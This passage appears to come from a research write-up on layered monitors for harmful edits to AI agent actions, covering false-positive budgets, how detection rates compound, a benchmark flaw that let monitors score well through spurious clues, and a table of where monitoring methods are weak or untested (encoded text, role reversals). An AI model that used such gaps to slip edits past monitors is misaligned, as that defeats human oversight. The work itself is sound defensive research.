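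A layer's false-positive limit depends on what the layer does when it flags a text. False alarms add up across layers, so four layers that block texts would each need a limit of 0.25% to keep the total at 1%. A layer that only sends flagged texts to another model, as Anthropic's probe does, can have a looser limit.

The final step matters because errors can add up across layers. If an embedding filter sends 60% of harmful edits to a language model that catches 95% of them, the two layers together catch only 57%. A field check that runs on every payment doesn't depend on the filter. It usually has no threshold to adjust, so the operator should just count how many legitimate actions it blocks.

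The test set can also contain accidental clues. In an early version of the benchmark that Xu built, two language models approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could score well just by flagging larger or later values. Correcting this overturned three of the study's findings. To avoid such clues, half the faulty rewrites in a payment test should raise the amount and half should lower it, and half the negation edits should add "not" and half should remove it.

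### Where the evidence is missing

Few studies have tested these alternatives on minimal pairs. The table summarises the evidence for each distinction and marks combinations without direct evidence as "untested". Role reversals are the largest gap in the evidence, but sentences like the payment instructions above would be enough to start testing them.

| Representation | Negation | Small harmful edit | Role reversal | Encoded text | Code or another language |
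|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level comparison | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Entailment model | Mixed: good with GPT-5, unreliable with a small model | Good with GPT-5 in one test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Guard model | Indirect evidence of errors, mostly in small models | Mixed results on vulnerable and patched code | Untested | Poor without decoding or special training | Good on requests written as code in one test |
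| Activation probe | Untested | Untested | Untested | Good when the model knows the cipher, but without harmless ciphered text in the test | Untested |
| Action record | Untested | Good where a rule covers the changed field, in one small test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
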